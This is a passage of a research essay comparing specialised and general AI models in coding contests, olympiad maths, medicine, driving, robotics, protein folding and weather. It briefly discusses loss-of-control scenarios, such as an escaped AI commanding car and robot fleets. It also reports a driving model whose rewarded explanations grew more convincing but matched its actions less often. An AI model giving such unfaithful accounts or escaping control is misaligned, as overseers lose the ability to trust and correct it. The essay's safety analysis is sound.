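Later work at the chip maker NVIDIA suggests that it would have. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) revived a pipeline much like o1-ioi's, which generates many candidate programs, clusters them by behaviour and ranks them. Using it with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, they reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 problems.

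Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) specialised the models as well, in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. They collected 22,000 contest problems, had a strong general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write out solutions with its reasoning, and fine-tuned two of NVIDIA's general models on the results. The smaller one, Nano-CC, has 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 3 billion at a time. On single attempts at the 2025 problems, its score rose from 130 to 280 with fine-tuning and to 291 with reinforcement learning. The researchers then let it submit ten programs per problem in each of five rounds and gave it the scores after each round. This raised its score to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3.

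For comparison, NVIDIA's large general model, which uses 55 billion parameters at a time, scored about 273 on single attempts before any specialising. A specialised model therefore beat a general one from the same company that uses about eighteen times as many parameters at a time, so anyone who only needs contest programs can use a much smaller model.

The larger specialised model, Ultra-CC, attempted the 2026 problems during the contest, with the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. It scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best human scored 498.27. The run was unofficial and the organisers did not supervise it. It also used up to 760 high-end NVIDIA chips, which no contestant had. Ficek and colleagues compare this result with human scores and with five later runs of Ultra-CC, which used their standard five-round procedure and averaged 521.72. They don't compare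 it with any other AI system, so we can't tell how the best general models of 2026 would have done under the same conditions.

In tests on the 2025 problems, each specialised model scored lower on single attempts than the general model whose solutions it had learned from. Nano-CC got 48.5% of the available points and Ultra-CC got 50.7%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the general model they learned from, got 55.3%. A second version of Ultra-CC, which learned from the stronger general model GLM-5.2, got 59.4%, while GLM-5.2 itself got 66.0%. Specialising still helps in programming, especially for small models, but these specialised models depend on general ones both as a starting point and as a source of solutions to learn from.

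### From AlphaProof to a general Gemini model

Google DeepMind's entry for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) was much closer to a narrow system. It consisted of two programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. To train it, the company adapted a Gemini model to translate about a million mathematics problems into formal statements. AlphaProof then searched for proofs or disproofs of these statements and trained on those that passed the check, which helped it solve harder problems. It kept training during the contest, on variations of the contest problems. AlphaGeometry 2 handles only geometry. It combines a symbolic reasoning engine with a language model trained from scratch on artificial geometry data.

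Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the two programs solved four of the six problems and earned 28 of 42 points, one short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. AlphaGeometry 2 then solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, but some of the other solutions took up to three days. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Neither program solved the two problems in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement).

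A year later the company used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its general model that explores several possible solutions at once. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it solved five of the six problems and earned 35 points, enough for gold. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, with no need for translation, and finished within the contest's time limit.

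The gap between 28 and 35 is weak evidence on its own, because the two scores come from different sets of problems and seven points is the value of one problem. The saving in time and expert labour is more convincing. However, the company had given this Gemini extra training on theorem-proving and other multi-step reasoning, a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and some general hints about olympiad questions, so it was not quite the ordinary product. Like o1-ioi, it was a general model with a fair amount of specialisation, but it did not have o1-ioi's elaborate machinery.

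Two months later, a version of the same model reached gold-medal level at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest. In *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, Lin and Cheng (2025) describe that result as building directly on the olympiad work. AlphaProof would have needed substantial rebuilding to move into competitive programming, because its answers are proofs in Lean. Much of what the company had paid for in mathematics was therefore useful again in programming, which is the expected benefit of sharing costs across fields.

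The switch from AlphaProof to Gemini also meant losing automatic proof checking. AlphaProof is fairly close to the system that Yudkowsky and Soares consider safe enough in principle, an AI that only outputs proofs for an automatic checker. The checker also makes the proofs trustworthy, since it rejects invalid steps even when the argument is persuasive. Human experts had to read Gemini's proofs. Olympiad coordinators can do that for six problems, but it would be slow for thousands.

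DeepMind has therefore kept its formal systems. It published AlphaProof's method in *Nature* in November 2025, and Luong and Lockhart expect future tools to combine fluent language with formal checking. In such tools, a general model would propose a proof and a narrow program would check it. The checking program would protect users against wrong proofs, but it would not limit what else the general model can do.

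### Medprompt and the medical exams

Language models that developers trained specially on medical text once had a clear advantage over general ones. That was true of the first generation of foundation models, according to Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* By 2023 the best-known medical model was Med-PaLM 2, which Google had made by fine-tuning its general model PaLM 2. Nori and colleagues, nearly all of them at Microsoft, tried to beat it using OpenAI's GPT-4 with no further training at all. They changed only the prompt, meaning the text that the model receives with each question. Their method, Medprompt, has three steps:

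1. Software finds the five most similar questions in a set of practice questions and puts them in the prompt with worked answers.
2. GPT-4 writes the reasoning for those worked answers in advance. If its reasoning leads to the wrong answer, the software throws the example away.
3. GPT-4 answers the exam question five times, with the multiple-choice options in a different order each time, and the most common answer counts.

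On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with a simple prompt and 90.2% with Medprompt. GPT-4 with Medprompt also beat Med-PaLM 2 on seven of the other eight sets of questions, one of them by only 0.2 points, and tied on the eighth. Med-PaLM 2's methods needed as many as 44 runs of the model per question, while Medprompt needed five.

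The researchers set aside a fifth of the questions until they had settled on the method, and GPT-4 did slightly better on those than on the rest, so it is unlikely that they had simply tuned the prompts to particular questions. They could not rule out that some of the questions were in GPT-4's original training data.

The phrase "prompting alone" slightly understates the medical material involved, since Medprompt takes its examples from medical practice questions. The study also does not show that medical training is useless. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 were different models from different companies, and nobody could test a version of GPT-4 with Med-PaLM 2's medical training. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 scored five points below Med-PaLM 2 on MedQA.

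Nothing in Medprompt's design is specific to medicine, which may be the more important finding. Nori and colleagues used it unchanged on exams in law, accounting, philosophy, nursing and several other subjects. The average gain over a plain prompt was 7.3%, compared with 7.1% in medicine. A company with customers in ten professions could adapt one model to all of them without training it separately for each.

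### Doctors' own questions

Similar disagreements have since arisen over commercial tools. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI both use language models to answer doctors' clinical questions. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared them with general models, and *Nature Medicine* later published the study. The general models in the published version were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

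GPT, Gemini and Claude all did better than two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate, in the tests described in eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On licensing exam questions, Gemini led with 97.4%, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. The gap was wider in open-ended medical conversations, where GPT scored 88.0% and the clinical tools just over 60%. The general models also did better on real queries from physicians.

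The study was controversial. One reviewer of the first draft thought its findings on exam scores might be right but its design was fundamentally flawed (the review is in the journal's *Peer Review File*). Simon Spichak, a journalist who covered the dispute, points out that there is little independent evidence on whether either kind of tool improves patients' health.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They took 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence and asked 149 American physicians to compare pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, without knowing which system had written them. For each system, the researchers subtracted the share of comparisons it lost from the share it won. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini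 3.1 Pro each scored about −2, and GPT-5.5 scored −21. OpenEvidence's biggest lead was in the quality of its sources.

This result also calls for caution, partly because OpenEvidence ran the survey, although it did so under a plan agreed with the researchers. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. The questions came from its own users, who may send it the kinds of question it handles well. On questions from a separate public benchmark, it still came first, but its lead on accuracy shrank to 14 points.

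Feng and colleagues suggest several reasons for the conflict with the earlier finding. The physicians' queries in the earlier study came from an institution's ChatGPT service, and 12 physicians from one institution graded the answers one at a time against fixed criteria. So each type of product did better on questions from its own users. Both results may be correct, since doctors may ask the two kinds of tool for different things.

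Neither comparison tests narrow AI. OpenEvidence covers all of medicine and answers in free text, which takes a lot of general language ability. Feng and colleagues attribute its advantage to engineering and customisation for a particular group of users, and say that general models could serve the same purpose.

### What the exams leave out

Nori and colleagues warned in 2023 that exam scores do not show how useful a model would be in practice. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and, usually, the possible answers, whereas a doctor must first gather the facts by questioning the patient and ordering tests.

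Newer benchmarks are meant to cover more of the job, and general models do much worse on them. *KlinikeBench* (2026) scores models separately on reaching a diagnosis, using tools and asking the questions that a case requires. Claude Opus 5 got the diagnosis right in 90.7% of cases but met the benchmark's strict overall standard in only 29.4%. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, the figures were 87.4% and 24.3%. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) tested three leading general models on five difficult cases, using 184 marking criteria written by clinicians. The models met 80% to 90% of the least important criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. Five cases are very few, but the pattern is worrying because an exam that counts every item equally would hide it.

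The same gap affects specialised models. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes medically tuned models that improved on exam-style questions but did slightly worse than their base models on tasks from real patient records. It attributes this to the training data, much of which came from exams or artificial text and so didn't resemble the records.

This comparison is also cleaner than most because a tuned model and its base model are the same size and nearly the same age. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) made a similar comparison and found that MedGemma, Google's medical version of its Gemma model, was about as accurate as ordinary Gemma models of the same size. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* also found no general advantage for medical models, but cautions that the systems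 it compared differed in age and scale as well as training.

At least one result favours specialised models. In *MEDSYN* (2026), a test on complex clinical cases, medical models averaged 64% in cardiology and respiratory medicine. The leading commercial models averaged 60%, and general open models with ten times as many parameters as the medical ones averaged 46%. The researchers suspect that medical training helps models learn patterns such as the link between the shape of a heart trace and events in the heart. They describe these specialties as a local exception, and the commercial models performed more evenly across the whole range.

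### Small models for routine work

Most of these tests reward difficult reasoning, which favours large models, but much of the work that organisations want to automate is repetitive and fairly easy. An online hospital, for example, has to sort patients' messages by type, such as requests for repeat prescriptions. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* reports that MacBERT, a language model with only 0.1 billion parameters, did this better after training on the hospital's own data than both a general model with 7 billion parameters and a medical chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was uneven because the two larger models had no training on that data. Still, the hospital has the data to train the smaller model, which is far cheaper to run.

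Whether a small model saves money overall depends mainly on how many messages it handles. Suppose, using invented prices, that a small model costs $50,000 a year to build and maintain, plus $0.0002 per message, while a general model costs nothing to set up and $0.01 per message. The small model saves $0.0098 per message, so it pays for itself at about 5.1 million messages a year, or 14,000 a day. A single clinic would never receive that many, but a national service might receive 14,000 in a morning. If the hospital keeps changing its categories and has to retrain the model, the break-even point rises.

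This is the most encouraging of the cases for safety. A model that can only return one of a fixed list of categories is fully narrow, and here it is also the cheaper option. Nano-CC is a less clear example. It began as a general model, and Ficek and colleagues tested it only on programming, so their results don't show how many of its other abilities remain.

Large models may also come to use small ones. *Generalist large language models in a specialized world*, a study of Italian medical exams, suggests that a general model could interpret each request and pass it to a small specialised model where one exists. This resembles Drexler's collection of services, except that a general system would direct it. The arrangement would reduce running costs while keeping the general model.

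### Why developers switched

Of the three possible causes, better performance has good support in programming and mathematics, although the general models were also newer. In medicine, comparisons between models of the same size show only that a general model often loses little or nothing by lacking medical training, not that it gains from being broad. If quality is about equal, cost is likely to decide which model people use.

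General models save labour. o3 needed no contest strategy, Gemini needed no translators, and Medprompt worked in law and accounting without changes. But specialising can be cheaper, as it is for the hospital with a large volume of messages and for a small programming model that replaces a much bigger one.

There is less evidence that rivalry caused the switch. The blogger Simon Willison notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that OpenAI announced the same 35 points at the 2025 olympiad shortly before Google did. The companies were clearly competing for attention, but DeepMind had already tested a natural-language system based on Gemini at the 2024 olympiad, where its formal systems won silver. It therefore didn't turn to general models merely in response to OpenAI's announcement a year later. DeepMind publicly explains the switch in terms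 of speed and flexibility and doesn't mention rivalry, but this omission proves little, because a company would be unlikely to admit that it switched out of fear.

Customers evidently will choose a focused product over a more general one when it suits their work. Physicians were sending OpenEvidence more than a million questions a day in 2026, although ChatGPT and its rivals were available and could answer questions on any subject. This counts against the simplest version of the competition argument, in which customers desert any product that is less general. But OpenEvidence is focused in its sources, tuning and intended users, and a developer can narrow all three while still using a broadly capable language model underneath.

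## Self-driving cars and robots: adding general reasoning to single-task machines

OpenEvidence covers all of medicine, so its makers have good reason to build it on a language model. A driverless taxi only has to drive, yet several leading developers now start from a general model and train it to drive a car or move a robot's arm. Their products may still do one kind of work, but the underlying models were trained on far more than driving or lifting.

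### From modules to a single model

Older self-driving systems pass information along a chain of separate modules. A perception module finds vehicles, people and lane markings in the data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. A prediction module estimates where each road user will go next, and a planning module chooses a path. Engineers define what data each module passes to the next. This makes faults easier to trace, but the planner receives only the information that the format includes. If the perception module outputs only the position of a stationary pedestrian 20 metres ahead, the planner can't take into account that the pedestrian is a police officer waving traffic back.

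Developers have since made two changes, and only the second makes the system more general. The first was to train a single network to turn sensor data into a path, with no hand-built formats in between. Such a network is still narrow if it learns only from driving. The second was to take a vision-language model, which has learned from a broad collection of images and text, and train it further to output movements. Researchers call the result a vision-language-action model.

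Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, combines older and newer designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that merges camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower one for unusual scenes. The company trained the slower one using Gemini, then fine-tuned it on driving. Both feed a third component, which predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths. The system still produces an explicit list of objects and road features, as the older designs did, and separate software in the car checks each proposed path.

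### How one model gets from pictures to a path

NVIDIA has published a more detailed account of its own driving model, in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The model works in four steps:

1. It receives pictures from two front cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, along with a record of the car's recent movement. It can also take route instructions as text. Software turns each picture into tokens, the units of data that a language model processes.
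2. A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason writes a sentence or two about what the car should do and why. At one building site, for example, it wrote that the car was nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers.
3. A smaller network, the "action expert", takes in the reasoning and the larger model's internal record of the pictures. It starts from random numbers and corrects them over several rounds until they form 64 pairs, one for each tenth of a second. Each pair gives an acceleration and how sharply the path should curve.
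4. Ordinary equations of motion convert the pairs into positions on the road. If the car is travelling straight at 10 metres per second and the first pair tells it to brake at 2 metres per second squared, it will be 0.99 metres further on after a tenth of a second and moving at 9.8 metres per second.

The whole process takes 99 milliseconds in a car. Conventional control software then steers and brakes to follow the path.

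The second step adds the general knowledge. NVIDIA trained Cosmos-Reason on 3.7 million questions about pictures and video to teach it how the physical world works. NVIDIA then added material from driving, robotics, healthcare, retail and logistics, hoping that common sense from one field would help in another. The third step is based partly on a robot model by the start-up Physical Intelligence. Once cars and robots run on the same kind of model, a technique for one is fairly easy to reuse in the other.

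### What general training added to a robot

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) is one of the earliest and most informative experiments on adding general reasoning to robots. The researchers trained two of Google's vision-language models to control a robot arm on a wheeled base. They wrote each movement as a string of eight whole numbers, so the models could produce movements the same way they produced words. The robot data came from 13 robots that spent 17 months in an office kitchen, picking up, moving and placing objects. The researchers mixed this data with the models' original web data during training, then compared the resulting models with RT-1, a much smaller model that had the same robot data but no vision-language training.

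| Model | Parameters | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms | New kinds of instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 35 million | 92% | 32% | 17% |
| RT-2, based on PaLM-E | 12 billion | 93% | 62% | 40% |
| RT-2, based on PaLI-X | 55 billion | 91% | 62% | 60% |

General training made no real difference to tasks the robot had practised, but it nearly doubled success on unfamiliar ones. The new instructions included moving a drink can to a picture of Taylor Swift and putting a banana near the sum of two plus one. The robot data didn't cover celebrities or arithmetic, so the models must have learned about them from the web.

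RT-2 was also hundreds of times larger than RT-1. To separate the effect of size from that of general training, the researchers trained a version with 5 billion parameters on robot data alone, and it succeeded on only 9% of the unfamiliar tasks. The same model scored 42% when it started from general training, and 44% when web data was also kept in its later training. However, the 9% understates what a narrow system could do, since RT-1 scored 32% because its small network suited the small set of data. Compared with RT-1, extra size and general training together added 12 percentage points for the 5-billion-parameter model and about 30 for the 55-billion-parameter model.

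Brohan and colleagues also tested MOO, a system that used a vision-language model only to identify the right object, while a separate network similar to RT-1 controlled the arm. MOO scored 35% on the unfamiliar tasks, barely better than RT-1 alone. This fits Rohin Shah's observation that systems trained as a whole tend to beat systems assembled from parts, although MOO's controller was also much smaller than RT-2.

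RT-2 learned no new movements from the web. It couldn't fold a towel, wipe a surface or reliably pick something up by its handle, and in one test it pushed a pen in the right direction but the pen rolled off the table. RT-2 was also slow. The largest version was too big to run on the robot, so it ran on Google's servers and sent only one to three commands a second. Google DeepMind has kept the same approach in its later Gemini Robotics models, which build on Gemini.

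### Weaker evidence from the road

NVIDIA's main test of Alpamayo-R1 compared two versions of the model. Both started with the same broad training, but only one learned to write out its reasoning before choosing a path. The results therefore show the value of explicit reasoning, not of broad training.

On difficult recorded scenes, each version proposed six paths, and the researchers measured how far the closest one was from the path the car actually took. The average error over six seconds was 0.87 metres with reasoning and 0.99 metres without it. On more ordinary scenes the difference was smaller, at 0.79 metres with reasoning and 0.83 metres without it.

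The researchers then let the model drive in a simulator, on 75 difficult scenes of 20 seconds each. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, whatever the simulated car did. With reasoning, the car left the road in 11% of scenes, compared with 17% without it. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, but the margins of error were two to three points, so this drop may be due to chance. When the researchers left out close encounters that weren't the car's fault, the average distance between incidents was 0.86 kilometres without reasoning and 0.87 with it. These results are promising for a research model, but they are far from showing that it can drive safely without supervision.

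The model's written reasoning did not always predict what the car would do. Before reinforcement learning, the stated decision matched the path 62% of the time. Rewarding the model for better reasoning alone made its explanations more convincing but reduced the match to 53%. The researchers had to separately reward agreement between the stated decision and the path, which raised the match to 85%, so an inspector who relied on the explanations would still be wrong fairly often.

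Specialised training also remains useful. Cosmos-Reason scored 66.2% on a public test of questions about driving scenes, compared with 62.2% for the best ordinary vision-language model tested. As with the medical and programming models, the developers got their best results by specialising a general model.

Waymo has far more experience on real roads. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) gives the company's own figures of more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, and between 82% and 92% fewer crashes than average human drivers in three categories of severity. These figures describe the whole system, including the lidar, the maps and the software that checks each path. Waymo doesn't say how many crashes the Gemini-trained component has prevented, so that component's value to the taxis could be large or close to zero.

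### Why developers made the change

Developers most often say they add general reasoning to handle rare situations. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire. The lane beside it may be clear, so a system that checks only for free space would drive past, while a model with general knowledge about fire can suggest turning round. When NVIDIA (2026) announced its Alpamayo models in January 2026, it likewise presented them as a way to handle the "long tail" of unusual events.

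Driving data alone is a slow way to learn about such events. If a hazard occurs once in 20 million miles, a fleet that has driven 100 million miles will have encountered it about five times. The web contains many pictures and descriptions of burning cars, and a general model has already learned from them.

Cost is part of the same reasoning. Brohan and colleagues thought that nobody was likely to collect as much robot data as the web provides in text and images, and they noted that the training of existing vision-language models was already paid for. Barnett thought Drexler had missed this advantage of sharing costs. The wish to remove hand-built parts is a separate motive. *Alpamayo-R1* mentions their removal as a benefit of training one network from sensors to path, but a company can train such a network on driving data alone, so this motive explains the first change in design better than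 the second.

There is little direct evidence that rivals forced the change. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, interpreted NVIDIA's decision to give Alpamayo away as a bid to become the "Android of Autonomy" while Tesla keeps its software closed. That is a journalist's inference about why NVIDIA shared the model, not why it made the model general. In a 2024 Waymo post, research head Drago Anguelov described combining driving methods with generative AI as an opportunity. Waymo was already carrying hundreds of thousands of riders a week, so it was hardly a struggling company copying its competitors. It also shares a parent company with the makers of Gemini, which presumably made the experiment cheaper. None of this rules out rivalry, but better handling of rare events is enough to explain the change.

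If that explanation is right, developers should have less reason to use general models where unusual events are few. A shuttle that follows a fixed loop around an airport at walking pace can stop and wait for help when something odd happens, but a taxi that does this on a motorway creates a new danger.

### Where a car may drive itself

Every self-driving system has an operational design domain, the declared conditions in which it may drive the car. A maker might limit the system to motorways with a central barrier, in daylight and dry weather, at up to 60 kilometres an hour. Outside those conditions, the system should stay off, hand over to a person or bring the car to a safe stop.

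This is a scope limit, so a company could replace a narrow driving network with a descendant of Gemini and keep the same streets, hours and speeds. It could also let an existing network drive in a new city after enough testing, without making the network more general.

The new Mercedes-Benz CLA shows that a more capable model needn't have a larger role. Electrek reported that it would be the first production car with NVIDIA's full driving system, including Alpamayo's reasoning. But NVIDIA describes the car's system as "level 2" assistance, in which a human driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible. The company promotes the same family of models for level 4, in which the car needs no human driver inside its declared domain. The two levels differ mainly in how much evidence the maker has that the system is safe, and in who is responsible for a crash.

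Regulators have widened these limits in steps. The first United Nations regulation for cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane, adopted in 2020, allowed speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour. A 2022 amendment raised the maximum to 130 and permitted automatic lane changes. Companies also widen their own limits when they think they are ready. Waymo began carrying the public on freeways in November 2025, after years of keeping them on slower streets. Such decisions depend on how well the vehicle drives, and the UN rule applies regardless of whether its software learned from driving alone or from the whole web.

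That is reasonable for road safety, but a declared domain doesn't show when the underlying model becomes more general. Widening the domain may even encourage developers to make the model more general, because every new road type and climate brings its own unusual events, and general knowledge is most useful for handling those.

### Does the car still pose a negligible risk?

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international group of scientists, uses Aguirre's three properties to argue that even a car that drives better than any human would pose a negligible risk of loss of control, because it isn't general. The argument is convincing for a car whose software has only ever learned to drive, but less obviously right for one whose software is derived from Gemini, because that software might have kept abilities unrelated to driving.

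RT-2 kept some general ability. Its developers left web data in the training mix so that the model would not forget what it knew. During a robot task, software restricts its output to movements, but it can still answer an ordinary question about a picture in words. Its narrowness during robot work is therefore a scope limit. The largest version runs on a server, so in effect a general model controls the robot from a distance.

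Waymo's taxis are probably narrower. The large models stay in the company's data centres, where they are used to train smaller "student" models that run in the cars. The students learn to reproduce the large models' outputs, a process called distillation. If a student is trained only on driving, nothing in that training would preserve an ability to persuade or hack. But Waymo says that distillation passes on the large model's "rich world understanding and reasoning capabilities", and that the software in the car mirrors the large model's structure. So the company is trying to preserve some breadth, and outsiders can't tell how much the smaller models keep.

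Researchers could test whether a car's model has lost its earlier general abilities by measuring how much further training it needs before it can hold a conversation or write a program. If it needs about as much as an untrained network of the same size, the abilities are gone. If it needs only a few hours, the model still has them, and the car is narrow only in the way that a chatbot with strict instructions is.

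Even in the worse case, the car itself would be badly placed to escape. The part that controls its movement outputs only a path, which can't be used to send an email or move money. The model is small enough to run in a car many times a second, so it is likely to be much weaker than the leading general models. In 2025 the Consensus reported broad agreement that even general-purpose AI did not yet have the abilities needed for a loss of control. That finding becomes less reassuring as the parent models improve, but the other two reasons do not depend on it.

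The claim therefore still holds for the driving system in a car, though for a different reason. Older software was safe because it contained only knowledge about driving. The safety of a model distilled from a general one depends on what distillation removed and what the model can output. A developer can remove the limits on output without changing how the car drives. If it let the same model talk to passengers, book repairs, pay for charging and browse the web, it would have built a general agent that can also drive a car.

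General models can also improve a self-driving car without running in it. Waymo (2026) has built a driving simulator on Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional worlds. The simulator can generate rare situations, such as a car coming the wrong way down the road, and the driving software can learn from them without acquiring Genie's other knowledge. This approach is close to Bengio and colleagues' suggestion that a general system should write the training data for narrow ones. It gives developers much of the benefit of a general model in rare situations while keeping the product narrow, although somebody still has to build and control the general system.

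The Consensus's example leaves out the risk that a different, more general AI system could take control of cars and robots. Bengio and colleagues expect an escaped AI to depend on people for physical work until robots are common and dexterous, and control of a fleet of capable machines could reduce that dependence. Keeping the driving model narrow would not protect against this, because the other system would do the planning and the cars would only have to drive.

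The reassurance about cars also doesn't apply to household and factory robots that are meant to follow any instruction. A taxi company doesn't need its cars to recognise celebrities, so it loses nothing if distillation removes that ability. But the makers of RT-2 treated following unfamiliar instructions as the main achievement. Customers buy that kind of robot for its breadth, so its makers have little reason to limit what it can do.

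## Biology and weather models: specialised systems that stay competitive and can still do harm

Specialised systems still clearly outperform general ones in weather forecasting and protein structure prediction, which makes these fields the best evidence so far that narrow AI can survive competition. Users want a ten-day forecast of wind, temperature and rain, or the structure of a protein, so the models don't need to handle unfamiliar instructions. Specialised biology models also test the claim that limiting generality makes AI safer, because some of them could help a person cause serious harm.

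### Protein structures

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to each other and to other molecules, such as DNA and drugs. The field's main public test is CASP, a contest in which research groups predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. At the 2024 contest, CASP16, AlphaFold 3's serious rivals were all specialised systems too.

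Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found AlphaFold 3 slightly better than methods based on AlphaFold 2 at predicting complexes of several proteins. The difference disappeared when AlphaFold 2 generated a very large number of candidate structures. AlphaFold 3's top-ranked predictions were about as good as those of the best methods. For single proteins, *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* reports a clearer advantage over AlphaFold 2, especially in judging which predictions to trust. The three best groups, all from one laboratory, had built AlphaFold 3 into their own software. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* recommends AlphaFold 3 to ordinary users as "at or very close to the state of the art".

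General models fall far short of this level. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave 180 protein sequences to recent chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek and asked them to give the position of one atom in each amino acid without using outside tools. They scored the answers with the TM-score, on which 1 is a perfect match with the true structure and anything above about 0.5 usually means that the overall shape is right. They compared the results with a chain of atoms that turns at random and with ESMFold, an older specialised predictor.

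| System | FoldBench proteins | CASP16 proteins | Proteins published in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESMFold | 0.841 | 0.750 | 0.902 |
| Best chat model on each set | 0.213 | 0.224 | 0.198 |
| Worst chat model on each set | 0.158 | 0.178 | 0.147 |
| Random chain | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.138 |

The chat models could follow the request, since 707 of their 720 answers were in a readable format, but their answers reflected very little knowledge of the structures.

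Liu and colleagues also tried to teach a general model to fold proteins. They connected Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, to two specialised networks, one that reads sequences and one that produces structures. This system scored 0.635 on the full set of CASP16 proteins, compared with 0.682 when they connected the two specialised networks directly, without a language model. The researchers also trained the two versions differently, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the language model, but there is no sign that it helped. Qwen's accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 77.4% to 70.3% after the protein training. The researchers hope that a later version will use what it has read about a protein to improve its predictions, but they have not tested this yet.

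### Weather forecasts

Conventional forecasts come from programs that simulate the physics of the atmosphere. The usual benchmark is HRES, a model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, instead learns from past weather records how the atmosphere tends to change over a few hours.

GraphCast and a similar model, Pangu-Weather, both outperform HRES in WeatherBench 2, a standard set of comparisons, according to *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025). According to *ClimateLLM* (2025), a proposal for forecasting with language models, GraphCast beat conventional models on 90% of the quantities tested. The same paper describes GenCast, a later DeepMind model that produces a range of possible forecasts, as more accurate than ECMWF's range of forecasts.

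Physics-based models still do better than AI models on record-breaking extremes, according to work cited in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026). This is plausible, because a model trained on past weather has no examples of a new record to learn from. GraphCast also needs a description of the current weather to start from, and the version meant for daily use takes it from ECMWF's system.

In forecasting, one kind of narrow system has been overtaking another. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, states that no such agent matches the specialised models at numerical prediction. Weather agents help after the forecast is made, for example by interpreting a warning or deciding which authority should respond. *AFDBench* (2026) similarly uses language models to write the discussions that accompany American forecasts, but takes the numbers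 from a weather model.

### Why general models have not caught up

Specialised weather models stay competitive partly because of their training data. According to *MAUSAM* (2025), a comparison of forecasting models over South Asia, GraphCast's developers trained it on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2018. Language models are trained on many weather reports, but those reports contain almost none of this detail.

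Many protein predictors use specialised data: they compare a protein with its relatives in other species, because two parts of a protein that tend to change together are often in contact. In Liu and colleagues' tests on the CASP16 proteins, the specialised predictor OpenDDE scored 0.872 with this data and 0.368 without it. The gap probably overstates how much the data helps, since a program designed to use such comparisons will do especially badly without them.

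Data can't be the whole explanation, because a general model's developer could train on the same records. The form of the output matters too. GraphCast predicts more than 80 quantities at each of about a million points, spaced a quarter of a degree apart across the globe. A ten-day forecast in six-hour steps therefore contains about 3.5 billion numbers. GraphCast calculates a whole map at once, using a network that passes information between neighbouring places. It finishes the forecast in under a minute, whereas a chat model writing 1,000 numbers a second would need about 40 days.

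Low running costs matter in biology too. Evo 2, a large model of DNA sequences, is expensive to run, so another team distilled it into a smaller model for studying how DNA folds inside cells. Arc Institute, the non-profit that led Evo 2's development, reports in *Evo 2: One Year Later* that the smaller model needs 500 times less time and memory and predicts this folding better than earlier models.

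Both fields also have a target that anyone can measure. Forecasters can check a prediction within days, and experiments can determine a protein's shape. Developers can train a model directly on its errors, and customers can see which model makes fewer. In driving, general knowledge was most useful for rare events that nobody had described in advance, whereas a protein predictor faces the same kind of question every time. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports that predictors of protein complexes scored about 0.8 out of 1 at CASP16 for identifying which parts touch. Experiments are probably more accurate, so developers still have room to compete on accuracy.

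These conditions are fairly hard to meet. Translation has good data and is easy to specify, but it takes broad knowledge and its quality is a matter of judgement, so general models do it well. Narrow systems are likely to last longest where the data is mostly numbers, the question never changes and the answer is easy to check.

### Designing molecules and viruses

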